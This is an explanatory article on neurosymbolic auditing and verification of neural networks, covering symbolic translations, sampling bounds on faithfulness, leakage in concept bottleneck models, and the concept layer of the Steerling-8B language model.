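# Neurosymbolic methods for auditing and verifying neural networks

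## What a translation into symbols is, and what it could guarantee

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, rather than from instructions that a programmer writes. The largest networks hold hundreds of billions of these numbers or more, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will do. Neurosymbolic methods combine neural networks with symbolic structures, such as programs, logical formulas, graphs and sets of named concepts, which are made of discrete parts that combine by explicit rules. Some researchers use the combination to make networks more accurate or to train them on less data. Others use it for oversight, translating a network's internal numbers or its answers into symbols that a person or a proof tool then checks. Because the check examines the symbols and not the network itself, its conclusions about the network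 are only as reliable as the translation.

### Networks, activations and transformers

Suppose a hospital ward wants a network whose input is a patient's temperature readings from four successive hours. It should output "rising" if every reading is higher than the one before, and "not rising" otherwise. For 37.0, 37.4, 37.9 and 38.3, the right output is "rising".

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which holds one number. To compute that number, the network multiplies the values of other neurons by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input is called an activation, or hidden state. A neuron could compare two readings with a weight of +1 on the current reading, a weight of −1 on the previous one, and a function that returns 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise.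 If the current reading is 37.4 and the previous one was 37.0, the sum is 0.4, so the neuron holds a 1. This neuron's meaning is clear because a person chose its weights. In a trained network, the same comparison may be spread over hundreds of neurons that also take part in other computations.

Most large models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words and on the ward are the four readings. Each token starts out with its own list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to that list. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it:

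- An attention head moves information between positions. At the third hour, a head could put nearly all its weight on the second hour and copy that reading across.
- An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It could compare the copied reading with the current one and write a mark: 1 for "higher than the previous hour", 0 for "not higher".

A head in a later layer could then collect the three marks at the last position. The final step turns the residual stream at that position into logits, one score for each possible output, and the model uses these scores to select its output.

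The same task has a short symbolic solution. It keeps the previous reading in memory, returns "not rising" as soon as a reading fails to exceed it, and returns "rising" if the readings run out first. This is a register automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and a few memory cells called registers. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this task with strictly increasing sequences of numbers in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*. In about two seconds, their search procedure found an automaton with two states and one register that classified every test sequence correctly. A transformer that they trained on the task scored 99.65%, so it disagrees with the automaton on roughly one test sequence in 300. The automaton solves the task, but it does not describe the network exactly because it doesn't reproduce the network's mistakes, which are the part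 that interests an auditor.

### A translation as a map

A translation needs a rule for matching numbers to symbols. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) defines this rule in general terms as an encoding map *i*, which sends each state of the network (the values of its neurons) to a set of interpretations. An interpretation assigns true or false to every statement in a logical language. In symbols, *i*: X → 2^M, where X is the collection of possible states, M the collection of interpretations, and 2^M the collection of all sets of interpretations.

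The map yields a set of interpretations because one state rarely determines whether every statement is true. When the ward network outputs "rising" for 37.0, 37.4, 37.9 and 38.3, that state corresponds to all interpretations in which Rising(37.0, 37.4, 37.9, 38.3) is true. These interpretations can differ on every other sequence. The intersection of such sets over all possible inputs, called M_N, contains exactly one interpretation, which is a complete table of the sequences that the network labels "rising". Let L be a set of sentences, such as "if a sequence is rising, its last reading is higher than its first", and let M_L be the set of interpretations that make L true. The network is a model of L if M_N is not empty and is contained in M_L. Once the map is fixed, "this network obeys L" is either true or false.

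An encoding proves nothing if the map is unrestricted. Take any network that always settles into one state, and define a map that sends this state to M_L. The network now "encodes" L, whatever L is. d'Avila Garcez and Odense mention a simple network that computes either OR or AND, depending on how one groups its states. Swapping labels can have the same effect. Suppose a neuron holds 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1. The neuron computes OR if 1 means true. It computes AND if 0 means true, because its output is then true only when both inputs are true. The philosopher John Searle made this point against computational theories of the mind, arguing that under a suitable map, the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar.

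So a map needs restrictions. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) requires that small changes in the state correspond to small changes in the interpretation. No general set of conditions exists yet, as the paper acknowledges. Its definition also assigns no meaning to hidden neurons, the ones between input and output, so a claim that some hidden activation stands for "higher than the previous hour" needs separate evidence.

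Exact encodings are rare in practice, so researchers measure how close a network comes to one. d'Avila Garcez and Odense use a measure they call fidelity, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 only if the network is a model of L. In one version, a network that gives three statements the probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 has a fidelity of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192 if, under L, the first two are true and the third is false. For extracted programs, researchers usually use a simpler measure called match accuracy, which is the share of test inputs on which the program and the network give the same output.

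### Where the symbols sit

Designers can put the symbols inside the network, in a layer trained to represent named concepts. The ward network would then have to store its three marks in that layer and compute its output from them alone. Some image classifiers work this way. Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and describe it in symbols after training, for example with a program that reproduces its outputs. Or they can keep the symbols outside the network and use them to check each answer.

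These choices differ in what a guarantee covers. With a concept layer, the symbols are part of the computation, so the output depends only on them unless another path bypasses the layer. A proof about an extracted description covers only the description, and someone still has to show that the description matches the network. An outside check covers one answer at a time and can be done without looking inside the network. It is pointless in the ward example, because a three-line script that checks the answer also solves the task. Outside checks are useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with a long mathematical proof.

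Researchers work on all of these. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies and sorted them by when symbols enter. Of these, 79 extract symbols from a trained network, 71 inject symbolic knowledge during training, and 123 use hybrid designs. For large language models, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, see the field settling on a symbolic wrapper that treats the model as an untrusted source of proposals.

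### Grounding, faithfulness and specification

A symbolic description of a network can guarantee something people care about only if three conditions hold, and each can fail while the others are met. Grounding means that each symbol stands for what its name describes. Faithfulness means that the description predicts what the network does, including when somebody intervenes on the network's internal values. Specification means that the property being checked is the one people want.

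One description of the ward network is "output 'rising' exactly when all three marks are 1", where a mark of 1 is supposed to mean "higher than the previous hour". This implies the property that the network outputs "rising" only if every reading exceeds the one before.

*Grounding fails.* Training has produced a mark that actually means "higher than the first hour". The readings are 37.0, 38.5, 37.6 and 37.8. All three later readings exceed 37.0, so all marks are 1 and the output is "rising", although the temperature fell by almost a degree in the third hour. The description still predicts the network perfectly, including how the output changes when someone overwrites a mark, but it gives the mark the wrong name. Tests on only smoothly rising and smoothly falling temperatures will not reveal the error, because the two meanings coincide there.

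*Faithfulness fails.* This time the marks mean what they should, but the network also outputs "rising" whenever the last reading is above 40, regardless of the marks. For the readings 37.0, 41.0, 40.5 and 40.2, the description gives "not rising" and the network gives "rising". Match accuracy is still 100% if the test data contain no reading above 40.

Interventions matter because they can expose errors in a description that agrees with the network on every input. Suppose the network writes correct marks but computes its output from a separate copy of the comparison. Overwriting a mark would then change the description's output but not the network's. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs the outputs to have some property, but it means that editing the marks won't correct the network.

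*Specification fails.* Grounding and faithfulness both hold, and the property holds for every input. The readings are 37.0, 38.2, 39.5 and 39.4. The network correctly outputs "not rising" because the last reading fell by a tenth of a degree, so no alarm sounds for a patient with a high fever. The property rules out false alarms, but the nurses care more about missed ones. A network that never output "rising" would also satisfy the property.

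This problem also arises in real experiments. Hong and colleagues tested whether small edits to a sequence change a network's output, across 19 tasks with two networks each. In 35 of the 38 cases, they found a sequence for which replacing a single number flipped the output, although the networks scored at least 97.75% on their tests. For some tasks, these flips may be a sign of fragility. But when the task is to recognise strictly increasing sequences, replacing one number often stops the sequence from increasing, which makes the flip correct. Requiring that small edits never change the output is therefore a poor choice for this task, though it is sensible for recognising handwritten digits.

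### What agreement on a sample proves

Faithfulness is the link that researchers most often support with a number, usually match accuracy on a sample. Simple arithmetic shows how much we can conclude from that number.

Let ε be the share of inputs, drawn from some distribution, on which the program and the network disagree. Suppose someone has proved that the program's output has a certain property on every input. The network's output has the same property wherever the two agree, so the property holds for the network on at least 1 − ε of inputs from that distribution. This does not guarantee the property for any particular input, because ε does not specify which inputs they disagree on. Anyone who needs certainty about one input has to run both and compare their outputs, which makes the program an outside check on the network.

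Nobody knows ε exactly, so it has to come from a sample. If the true share is ε, the probability that *n* independent inputs show no disagreement at all is (1 − ε)^*n*. Ruling out every ε for which this probability is below 5% leaves

ε ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that never showed up in a trial. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and warns that zero observed events do not show that a treatment is free of the effect.

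With 600 matching outputs, the bound on ε is 0.5%. A system that handles a million inputs a day could still depart from its description on 5,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires three million samples with no mismatches.

Hong and colleagues use a less strict test. They draw 600 fresh samples and accept an automaton with up to 30 disagreements, which guarantees at least 90% agreement at 95% confidence. The accepted automata had a median agreement of 99.6% on those samples. Their procedure tests a new candidate in each of up to ten rounds and keeps the first that passes. Each round adds another chance of a lucky pass, so 95% confidence per round could fall to 50% overall. They describe correcting for this with a larger sample, which at their settings means about 460 extra inputs per round.

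The transfer also works only for properties that concern one input at a time. "The output stays the same for every sequence close to this one" concerns many inputs, and the network may differ from the program on any of the nearby sequences. Hong and colleagues prove this kind of stability for their automata, but they state that the theorem covers only the automaton, so the network may still change its output at a nearby point where the automaton does not.

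The bound also doesn't protect against an adversary. It limits how often disagreements occur when inputs are drawn at random from the sampled distribution, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one disagreement, however rare. Even without an attacker, the bound can fail when the network is used in a new setting. For example, the ward network with the second route for readings above 40 had a description that passed every test. If the hospital switches to sensors that report in Fahrenheit, every reading will be above 40, the network will always output "rising", and the description will be wrong for every patient whose temperature isn't rising. The bound was calculated correctly from a large enough sample, but that sample contained only Celsius readings.

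### Audit and verification

Auditing means inspecting records and samples of behaviour, while verification means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. On the ward, an auditor might pull a thousand logged alarms and compare them with the patients' charts. A verifier would try to prove that, for all sequences of four readings between 30 and 45 degrees, the network outputs "rising" only if each reading is higher than the one before.

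Papers use "verification" and "auditing" differently. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) distinguishes verification from testing by requiring provable guarantees. The strongest guarantee it lists is Boolean, meaning that the method either confirms the property or returns a counterexample. It also accepts statistical guarantees where a proof is too hard, and the 3/*n* bound is one of these. Under the narrower definition of verification as proof over every input in the set, that bound is a result of auditing. Guo and colleagues use "auditing" as the broader term, which includes verification.

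Verification makes a stronger claim about the network than an audit does, but it doesn't replace one. A proof covers sequences that no patient has ever produced, but it cannot reveal that a sensor has slipped off and is measuring the blanket, which an audit of the records might. Verification also needs a formal specification. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a system must never enter an unsafe state. To use that as a specification, someone has to define which states are unsafe.

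The other obstacle is scale. According to Guo and colleagues, the difficulty of verifying a network directly grows exponentially with its depth and width, so large language models can't be verified unless one first replaces them with something much simpler. Extracted programs are appealing largely because proof tools can handle them. But one must then show separately that the program is faithful to the network, a step that a direct proof about the network doesn't need.

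### Advocates and sceptics

Advocates also promise benefits beyond proofs. Guo and colleagues argue that current AI governance standards mostly check that a company has a risk process, and seldom test whether a given decision was correct. They say symbolic parts would close this gap because reviewers could trace a decision through the rules and facts behind it, and engineers could correct an error by editing a rule instead of retraining. Institutions could then answer for the outcome.

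Guo and colleagues' own ratings are more modest than their programme. They grade five families of neurosymbolic design on verification, traceability and correction, and no family earns a high mark on all three. Designs that use named concepts as an intermediate step do well on traceability and correction but poorly on verification, because a network still has to recognise the concepts. They also report that clinicians' trust rises from about 67% to 94% when neurosymbolic explanations replace purely neural ones. They say several studies replicate this finding but cite only one. Trust also measures whether an explanation persuades, and a readable log that misdescribes the computation could persuade just as well. Guo and colleagues themselves name unfaithful logs as an open problem, and Stan and colleagues list measuring causal faithfulness at scale among the things the field cannot yet do.

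D'Avila Garcez (2025) writes in *Neurosymbolic AI* that extracting knowledge from networks as large as language models is "a daunting task, if not impossible", because of their scale. He regards extraction as the main bottleneck of the whole approach. His argument is brief and doesn't prove that extraction is impossible, but he has built translations between logic and networks since the 1990s and has every reason to hope that it is possible.

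His alternative is to extract knowledge from small parts of a network while it trains, reason about that knowledge, and then train further, measuring fidelity along the way. This could keep each translation small enough to check. But it requires access to the training process, so an outside auditor who receives only a finished model can't use it.

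## Image classifiers that decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes with named concepts from the start, so nobody has to extract them afterward. One network estimates a list of these concepts from an image, and a second, much smaller part computes the label from that list alone. The layer that holds the list is the bottleneck. Researchers built classifiers for faces and animals this way as early as 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and found that it now reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all.

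### Two losses and three ways to train

Call the image x, its true concept values c₁ to c_k, and its true label y. The first part of the model, g, turns the image into k concept scores. The second part, f, turns the scores into a label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong an output is. A bottleneck model has two of them. The concept loss L_C compares each score with the value that a person recorded for that concept, and the label loss L_Y compares the predicted label with the true one. Koh and colleagues combined them in different ways:

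- *Independent training* fits g to the recorded concepts and fits f to the recorded concepts and labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- *Sequential training* fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g actually produces, errors included.
- *Joint training* fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ). The number λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network, and nothing ties its scores to their names.

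People have to label concepts for the training images only. After that, the model estimates them itself.

### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They also tested it on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten graded concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

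| Model | Bird species wrong | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by two to seven percentage points. The loss was smallest under joint training, which can change the concepts to suit the label. The bird models got about 3% of concept values wrong, or three to four of the 112 per photograph.

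The design also lets a user correct the model. If a radiologist sees that an apparent bone spur is an image artefact, she can overwrite that score, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the recorded values. Correcting two concepts cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of concepts.

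The bird result overstates how well the method works. The original concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species, which gave every bird of a species the same labels. Correcting every concept therefore comes close to telling the model the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the result is optimistic, since real experts also make mistakes.

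One X-ray model's error, however, rose slightly when the model received the true concept values. It was a joint model with λ = 0.01, so the concepts had little weight in training. Its f had evidently learned to use information in the scores other than the concepts.

### How information leaks through a concept score

This is leakage, the information a concept's value carries beyond the meaning of its name. It happens mainly because f usually receives real numbers, such as 0.93, where a person reading the list sees only "yes".

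Ten yes-or-no concepts can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so they carry at most 10 bits. If the model stores each concept as an 8-bit score, the ten scores can carry up to 80 bits. Rounding the scores to yes or no uses one bit of each, and the concept labels constrain those ten bits but only loosely constrain the other 70. Naming one of 200 bird species takes fewer than 8 bits, so the spare capacity of two scores is enough to encode the species directly.

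Using this spare capacity lowers the joint training loss. Suppose two species both have striped chests and differ only in a feature that isn't on the concept list. If the model gives both a score of 0.99 for "striped chest", f has to guess between them, and the label loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the model instead gives one species 0.99 and the other 0.93, f can tell them apart and most of that loss disappears. With the usual logarithmic loss, the lower score adds about 0.06 to the concept loss, and λ = 0.01, the value that Koh and colleagues chose for birds, reduces this to 0.0006. Both scores still round to "yes", so the measured concept accuracy is perfect.

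Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training doesn't prevent this, even though g never sees the labels. They took images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and removed every 4 and 5. They then trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so they give no information about whether a digit is odd, and a model that used only the concepts would be right 50% of the time. But f, trained on g's scores for the two concepts, was right 69% of the time.

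The score for "4" reflects how far an image lies from g's boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the score partly records the digit's shape, which helps to predict whether the digit is odd. Scores can add information even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the images at random into "true" and "false" sides 100 times and used each division as a concept. The yes-or-no values predicted odd versus even with 78% accuracy, and the real-valued scores with 92%.

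### Measuring how much leaks

The digit experiment suggests a simple measure of leakage, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines formally as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. For the digits, this gives 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. The measure fails when the true concepts determine the label, because the best achievable accuracy is then 100% and no model can exceed it, however much it leaks.

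Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the information itself. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. Their leakage score for one concept is

max(0, [I(score; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label)).

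The measure is 0 if a concept's score contains no more information about the label than the true concept does. It would be 1 if the concept were unrelated to the label but its score completely determined the label. A second measure compares how much information the scores contain about one another with how much the true concepts contain about one another.

The problem may not show up in ordinary test results. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-drawn shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, the first model's label accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's fell to about 33%. The replacement only rounded each score to 0 or 1, which erased the information that the second model had been using.

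Raising λ reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. In models with real-valued scores, leakage levelled off above zero, and raising λ further worsened the labels or increased leakage again. Leakage also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when Parisini and colleagues deleted a large share of the concepts, as one would expect if leakage supplies information missing from the concept list.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) states that the standard bottleneck guarantees reasoning grounded in the defined concepts. These experiments show that the guarantee doesn't hold for real-valued scores.

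### Remedies and what they cost

**Hard concepts.** The most direct remedy is to round every score to yes or no before f sees it and to train the two parts independently. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in such models. However, the models lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. On a set of skin-lesion images, an f trained on the full list of true concepts distinguished benign from malignant lesions 99.9% of the time, compared with 84.0% for one trained on a shortened list. Rounding also cannot make a poor list meaningful, as the 78% from random yes-or-no concepts shows.

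**An extra unnamed channel.** Designers can add unnamed neurons, hoping that these will learn whatever the named concepts miss and keep that information out of the named scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent concepts, giving the model named neurons for two and one unnamed neuron that could learn the third. The unnamed neuron did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the named scores still leaked information. Koh and colleagues point out that unnamed neurons can also make corrections less effective. They may carry their own version of a named concept, so overwriting its score changes only part of what the model uses.

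**Concept embedding models** compute two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass f a blend of the two, weighted by the concept's score. These models are often as accurate as ordinary networks, but a list of numbers has far more room for leakage than a single score. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy on the bird photographs essentially unchanged, so that accuracy can hardly have come from the concepts. In their own tests, stronger concept training moved leaked information out of the scores and into the embeddings.

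**Leakage penalties.** *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes adding another term to the loss that penalizes a concept's score for containing information about anything other than that concept. If the penalty works, the model loses the accuracy it gained from the leaked information. The penalty is also hard to apply to embeddings, because estimates of mutual information become unreliable for long vectors.

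*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing leakage is the wrong aim, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will be too inaccurate to use. The paper instead recommends penalizing the model's label loss when every concept is set to its true value. This trains f to respond to corrections while keeping the leaked information available. With only 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed neurons, a model trained this way identified 73.3% of birds correctly, against 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra neurons. It also responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily for a species were the same in both models.

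This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly. It doesn't show how much the other 500 neurons contribute to a given decision, and the 26-point gap suggests that they often determine the outcome. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either if the list of concepts is incomplete. But this confuses inaccurate predictions with incomplete explanations. A model with hard concepts may misidentify the bird because it lacks a concept, yet everything that led f to its answer is on the list. The leaky model is the better choice for someone who only wants accurate predictions and a useful partial explanation, but it doesn't give an auditor a complete account of each decision.

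### When a model supplies the concept labels

Labelling 112 concepts on thousands of photographs is expensive, so many developers now use vision-language models such as CLIP, which scores how well a phrase fits an image. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested the effect of this using drawings of robots that belong to two invented types. They wrote the rule that determines the type, so they knew every true concept value. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy at telling the two types apart.

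| Concepts used in training | Basic model: before → after correcting every concept | Embedding model: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The 7 in the true rule | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% |
| 12 that annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% |
| The same 12, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| 12 written by a language model | 72.7% → 64.1% | 85.3% → 85.2% |

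Correcting a model's concept scores improves its accuracy when the concept labels are accurate, but when the labels come from CLIP, replacing every score in the basic model with the true answer leaves it little better than a coin toss. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. This corrected no errors, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on the exact scores, which any overwriting destroys. The same drop appeared on two real datasets.

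The embedding model's accuracy looks stable in the lower rows mostly because few of its scores were uncertain enough to be corrected. The procedure changed scores for only about 5% of robots, so the stable accuracy isn't evidence that the model's concepts are sound.

The second row shows that an incomplete list of concepts also limits accuracy, independently of leakage. The annotators' list named six types of foot, but 40% of the test robots had a type that wasn't listed. Even with every listed concept corrected, the basic model was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the others, because nobody can correct a concept that isn't on the list.

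### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a knee model never reports severe arthritis unless it has found a bone spur. If the model has ten hard concepts, f has only 1,024 possible inputs, and the auditor can run them all. The result is a proof that covers every X-ray, because the image can influence the label only through those ten answers. It concerns the model's finding of a spur, however. Whether that finding corresponds to a spur in the knee is a matter of grounding, which the auditor has to test on labelled images. (Grounding is harder still to secure when training supplies only final answers and no concept labels, as in some systems that combine networks with logic programs.)

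A weaker version of this proof is still possible with leaky real-valued scores. A proof tool can check that f never outputs "severe" while the spur score is below 0.5, whatever the other scores are. But the auditor can no longer treat the list of concepts as the reason for a decision, because two patients with identical lists may receive different grades. Counting such pairs in the model's records is an easy test for leakage. An unnamed channel usually makes the proof fail as well, since some setting of the extra neurons will probably produce "severe" whatever the spur score is. Designers who build concept layers into language models, such as Steerling-8B, face the same problem.

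If overwriting the spur score by hand changes the grade, then the grade depends on that score for that image. This doesn't show that the score represents the spur, because the new value may have changed the grade by erasing other information that had leaked into the score. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not a listed concept, so training may hide that information in the tumour-grade score. A clinician who corrects that score then also deletes the information about spread. A fair test should therefore compare the effect of a correction with the effect of the rounding that Skirzyński and colleagues used, and attribute only the difference to the correction.

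Parisini and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy after concepts are corrected to their true values as a sure sign of leakage, but they warn that a rise doesn't rule it out. Embedding models are often trained with such corrections, and some learn to put extra information about the label into whichever embedding matches the true concept value. Correcting a concept then selects the embedding with that extra information, and accuracy improves for a reason that has little to do with the concept.

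People also have to make the corrections. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 people in total. In one, participants classifying emails as legitimate or fraudulent were right 76% of the time unaided, 81% when they saw the model's label, and 83% when they also saw its six concepts, whether or not they could change them. The last two figures do not differ significantly. On the emails that the model got wrong, however, people who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the label. Across both studies, showing concepts improved on showing only the label only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to recognise and people interacted with the model.

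When a language model replaces the human corrector, its corrections help less than its overall accuracy suggests. In the robot experiments, a language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correcting.

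## Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in concept layer

A bird classifier can distinguish 200 species using 112 concepts. A language model needs a far longer list because it has to continue contracts, recipes and computer programs. Guide Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, compiled a list of over 33,000 concepts and trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, around it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They argue that a built-in concept layer reduces a language model's accuracy only slightly, and that the reduction doesn't grow as models get larger.

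Earlier concept-bottleneck language models used far fewer concepts. In the nearest precursor, CB-LLM (2025), Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT propose a short list of concepts for tasks such as sorting news stories. According to Gao and colleagues, CB-LLM also has an unnamed path beside the concepts, and adversarial training keeps concept information out of it. A second network is trained to predict the concepts from the unnamed path, and training changes the path until those predictions fail. Backpack language models, from 2023, store several "sense vectors" for each word and predict the next word from a weighted sum of them, but the senses have no names.

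### The case against explaining a model after training

Most interpretability researchers train a model first and look for explanations afterwards. Madsen and colleagues object that nothing in ordinary training makes such explanations come out right. They go through the main methods:

- A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read a concept off a hidden state. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may never use it.
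- A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features. Autoencoders that start from different random numbers find different features, and in one set of experiments random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on two kinds of test.
- *Deletion tests* remove an input word and measure how the output changes. Something has to go in the word's place, and a model that has never seen a blank may react to the strange input rather than to the missing word.
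- *Written reasoning* can be a plausible story that has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

They also have a more general worry that training can produce many models that are equally accurate but compute their answers differently, so even a perfect explanation of one model may describe an accident of its training run. They address this by settling the concept list, the meaning of "absent" and the way contributions add up before training starts.

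These are good reasons to distrust an untested explanation, but they don't show that every explanation produced after training fails. Researchers can intervene on a finished model to find out whether it uses a feature, and Gao and colleagues say such experiments give stronger evidence about individual components. Choosing the list of concepts before training fixes only their names, so two training runs could still store different information under the same name. Three quarters of the concepts in Steerling-8B aren't on the list, because the model forms them during training.

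### Atlas, the concept library

Guide Labs built the list with a system called Atlas, which works in three stages.

1. *Tagging.* Atlas splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 to 250 tokens. A language model, Mistral Small, gives each chunk 10 to 15 short tags. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
2. *Clustering.* Atlas groups tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. It discards about 17,000 that Mistral Small rates as incoherent, has the same model name the rest, and merges near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 entries.
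3. *Labelling.* A much smaller model learns from 2.3 million of the tagged chunks to assign concepts to any text. It then labels the whole training corpus of 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

Most of the entries are topics, and 38% belong to the sciences. About 80 labels cover tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups and only eight cover matters relevant to alignment. The labels are much more useful to an auditor checking whether a text is about tenancy law than to one looking for signs of deception.

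The labels that the model trains on are also rougher than the library. Mistral Small rated how well concepts fit their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 "moderately present". Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, and those assigned by the small labelling model averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or more as a success. Human raters scored matched samples about 0.4 points higher, so Mistral Small's ratings are probably not inflated, although it had also tagged and named the library it was rating.

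For that reason, Madsen and colleagues also ran a study with people. For each concept, they listed the words that are unusually common in text carrying its label. They measured this by lift, a word's frequency in that text divided by its frequency overall. If "lease" is one word in 500 in texts about tenancy law and one in 50,000 overall, its lift is 100. Nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts without the concepts' names. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and judged the list incoherent or noisy in 17%.

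Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written each name. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names taken from other similar concepts scored 2.72 or lower. Mistral Small appears to name a group of words at least as well as a person. The participants saw only words from the corpus and nothing from inside Steerling-8B, so the study supports the dictionary but does not test whether the model uses its entries correctly.

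### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps, beginning with those it predicts with the most confidence, whereas most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Guide Labs chose this design partly because training on text with blanks teaches the model to handle missing words, which makes deletion tests more meaningful.

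At each position, 32 transformer layers compute a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would compute the logit of a token y directly from h as ℓ_y = h · W_y, where W_y is the token's list of weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In Steerling-8B, the concept module sits between the hidden state and this last step.

One small network in the module estimates from h how strongly each known concept is present, as a number kᵢ between 0 and 1. Another network computes a similar number uⱼ for each of 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. Every concept also has a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers written Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The module multiplies each direction by its concept's strength and adds up the results:

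k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ,  û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ,  ε = h − k̂ − û

The residual ε is whatever part of h the concepts leave over. The output layer receives k̂ + û + ε, and because that layer only multiplies and adds, the logit splits into separate terms:

ℓ_y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones, so each logit has at most 160 concept terms plus the residual.

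Suppose the text so far is "The landlord refused to return the", and the model is choosing between "deposit" and "keys". With invented numbers, and only three concepts active, the sums might look like this:

| Term | Strength | "deposit" | "keys" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: tenancy law | 0.8 | 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 | 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.2 |
| Known: household items | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 |
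| One unknown concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3 |
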